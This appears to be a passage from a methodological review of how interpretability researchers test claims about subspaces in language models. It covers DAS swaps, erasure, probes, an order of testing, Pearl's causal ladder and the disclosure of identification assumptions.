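DAS ran on stored activations, and its swaps had to flip the prediction of a classifier trained on those activations. The language model's later layers weren't involved, so the result is closer to decoding than to an interchange intervention. The best number of dimensions was between one and five, but the AUC barely changed with the number. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32. After 32 rounds of INLP, a second erasure method, the AUC was still 0.58–0.75. INLP can miss the difference between the class means, so this result neither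 supports nor refutes a low-dimensional encoding.

The probe, the erasure and the DAS result all depend on the same activations and labels, and all three would look the same if no later layer read the subspace, so together they are little more than one test of whether the model uses the subspace. It is also unclear what the variable is, because Cho and colleagues mostly read activations from answers they had supplied. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for answers the model had generated.

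### Reading mixed results

Tests that can fail in different ways will often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement helps to locate the mistake.

| Result | Likely explanations | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes read the variable, but swapping the subspace does nothing | The information is a leftover, or the probe found the wrong direction | Swap the whole vector at the same place |
| Swapping works, but erasure does nothing | A second copy, an incomplete erasure or a dormant pathway | Refit a probe at this layer and later ones, and compare the swap with a whole-vector swap |
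| Erasure does harm, but swapping does nothing | General damage, or several copies that must change together | Erase random subspaces that carry as much of the activation, and swap all the copies at once |
| Swapping and erasure both work, but the label fails on separating pairs | The model uses the subspace for a different variable | Score rival variables on the same pairs |
| A large steering edit works, but a natural value does not | The direction can control the output, but the model may not use it | Swap between matched inputs in both directions |
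| The subspace has a much larger effect than the whole vector | The search found a direction that exaggerates the effect | Retrain to match the whole vector's effect, and clamp the later neurons |
| Swaps work for old words but not for new ones | The search memorized its training items | Split the data by word, and repeat the search on an untrained network |

The second row is the easiest to misread. Erasing the subspace may have no effect because the model stores other copies of the variable, so the experimenter should look for those copies before discounting a successful swap. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also warns about this redundancy.

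A probe can also succeed when the variable has no influence on the answer, and whether the variable has influence can depend on the prompt's length. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a risk disclosure into the financial filings of twelve companies and padded the filings with unrelated text. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was indistinguishable from that of neutral text. At 128,000 tokens, the model could still answer direct questions about the disclosure for every company. Its activations at the position of the disclosure still encoded the content, but probes at the position of the decision didn't recover it. A subspace claim tested only on short prompts might therefore not hold for long ones.

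When swaps fail, the scores on the training side help to explain why. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the search for a carry digit failed on held-out problems and scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the problems used to choose between training runs. The search had never found a solution, rather than memorizing one that failed to generalize.

### An order of testing

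The following order is a synthesis, not a published protocol. It puts cheap tests that can sink a claim before expensive ones.

1. Write down the layer, the position, the variable with its values, the range of inputs and the most plausible rival variables.
2. Swap the whole vector at that position between inputs that differ only in the variable. If nothing happens, look for the variable elsewhere, or at several positions together, before fitting a subspace.
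3. Fit one candidate from class means on balanced data and another with DAS. Compare the angles between them with those between random subspaces.
4. Fix the subspace. Measure swaps on new words and new sentence constructions, with a separate score for the pairs on which rival variables predict different answers. Repeat the whole search on an untrained network.
5. Install and remove the variable at natural values, and report both effects next to that of the whole vector.
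6. Erase the subspace, and fit new probes at this layer and later ones. If the variable survives, the effect of the erasure says little about whether the model needs it.
7. Identify components that write the subspace and components that read it, and check whether the later neurons stay within their natural ranges after a swap.
8. Use the proposed mechanism to predict the model's behaviour on new, unedited text.

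Fixing the subspace in step 4 matters because a researcher who refits it after each failed test selects for candidates that pass. If ten false candidates each have an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one will pass 97% of the time.

The steps needed depend on the claim. A claim that the subspace is sufficient to change the output needs steps 1–4 and the installation half of step 5. A claim that the subspace stores the variable and that the model uses it also needs a positive result from removal, or from erasure followed by a failed refit, and at least one positive result from step 7 or 8. Those two steps use the model's weights or its ordinary behaviour, so they don't share all the weaknesses of swaps. The GPT-2 direction for the position of a repeated name has strong evidence of this kind, since researchers knew which heads write and read it before they searched for the direction.

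If there are two copies, the experimenter should remove both, or claim only sufficiency for each.

### Stating the assumptions

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. At the lowest level, association, the claim is that number and the coordinates in the subspace vary together. At the middle level, intervention, the claim is that changing the coordinates changes the verb on average over a set of sentences. At the highest level, the counterfactual, the claim is that the verb in a particular sentence would have been different if the coordinates had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe gives evidence of association, and swaps and ablations give evidence about interventions.

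The ladder is coarser than Che and Li's grades. It puts control, sufficiency and use on the same level because they can all be average effects of interventions, even though they need different experiments. Counterfactuals may also be easier to reach in a network than Joshi and colleagues suggest, since an experimenter can rerun the same sentence with one edit and keep everything before the edit unchanged. It remains uncertain whether the edit changed number and nothing else.

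An equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. If all the test sentences lack attractors, "the subject's number" and "the nearest noun's number" belong to the same class, and more sentences of that type won't separate them. A new test narrows the class only if some hypotheses in it predict a different result from the others.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. Few papers state exactly which quantity they estimate, so the annotators relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the count depends on how literally those verbs are taken. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe the gaps between claims and evidence as potential, and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

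Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the evidence. They want papers to do five things:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
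- test at least one of them, or say what finding would count against each;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

One assumption behind a DAS result on grammatical number would be that swaps don't activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary sentences. Clamping the later neurons would partly test this. If the assumption were false, the result would still support the claim that the subspace can control the model's output, but not that the model uses it on ordinary sentences. Another assumption would be that the sentence pairs distinguish the subject's number from other variables that could explain the result. If they didn't, the subspace might store one of those variables instead.

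Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that the rule would change current practice. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one coder assessed them, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is.

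In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and they counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so finding 0 out of 30 is almost no evidence about the full papers. The case for disclosure rests on the ten-paper audit and on the argument itself, which doesn't depend on how many papers comply.

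### Whether a high IIA is enough

Some researchers accept a high IIA as sufficient. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". The theory of causal abstraction supports a version of this view, because it defines faithfulness relative to a set of interventions. If a network and an algorithm agree on every intervention in a stated set, the algorithm is a faithful description for that set, whatever pathways the network uses.

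Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a successful edit contributes to the case, but also require evidence that the proposed variables and dependencies match computation the original model performs. Lin and Liu likewise warn that a high IIA can reflect spurious alignments that the optimizer learned.

Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers state the scope of their claims. A high IIA on held-out pairs is enough to predict the effects of more swaps of the same kind. Monitoring the subspace on ordinary text to infer what the model is about to do requires evidence about ordinary text. The subspace claim also requires that evidence, because it includes the statement that the model uses the variable.

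The rest is an empirical disagreement about how often a swap test passes a false claim. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead of 30%, one pass would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to 0.82, and further tests would add little. Liu and Chen provide some support for a low rate, since very few successful DAS swaps in their unmodified models depended heavily on unnatural neuron values. But their check missed most in-range pathways and wasn't designed to detect a wrong label. Tanyel and Ayvaz's 93% suggests a high rate, but they counted even very small effects as passes.

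The false-positive rate also depends on the score that counts as a pass. In both networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use known algorithms, the wrong algorithm would have passed the test with linear maps at a threshold of 60% and failed at 90%. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* avoids a fixed threshold by reporting only the margin over random subspaces and simpler swaps. That margin is easier to compare between models, but turning it into a probability would still require false-positive rates from networks whose variables are known.
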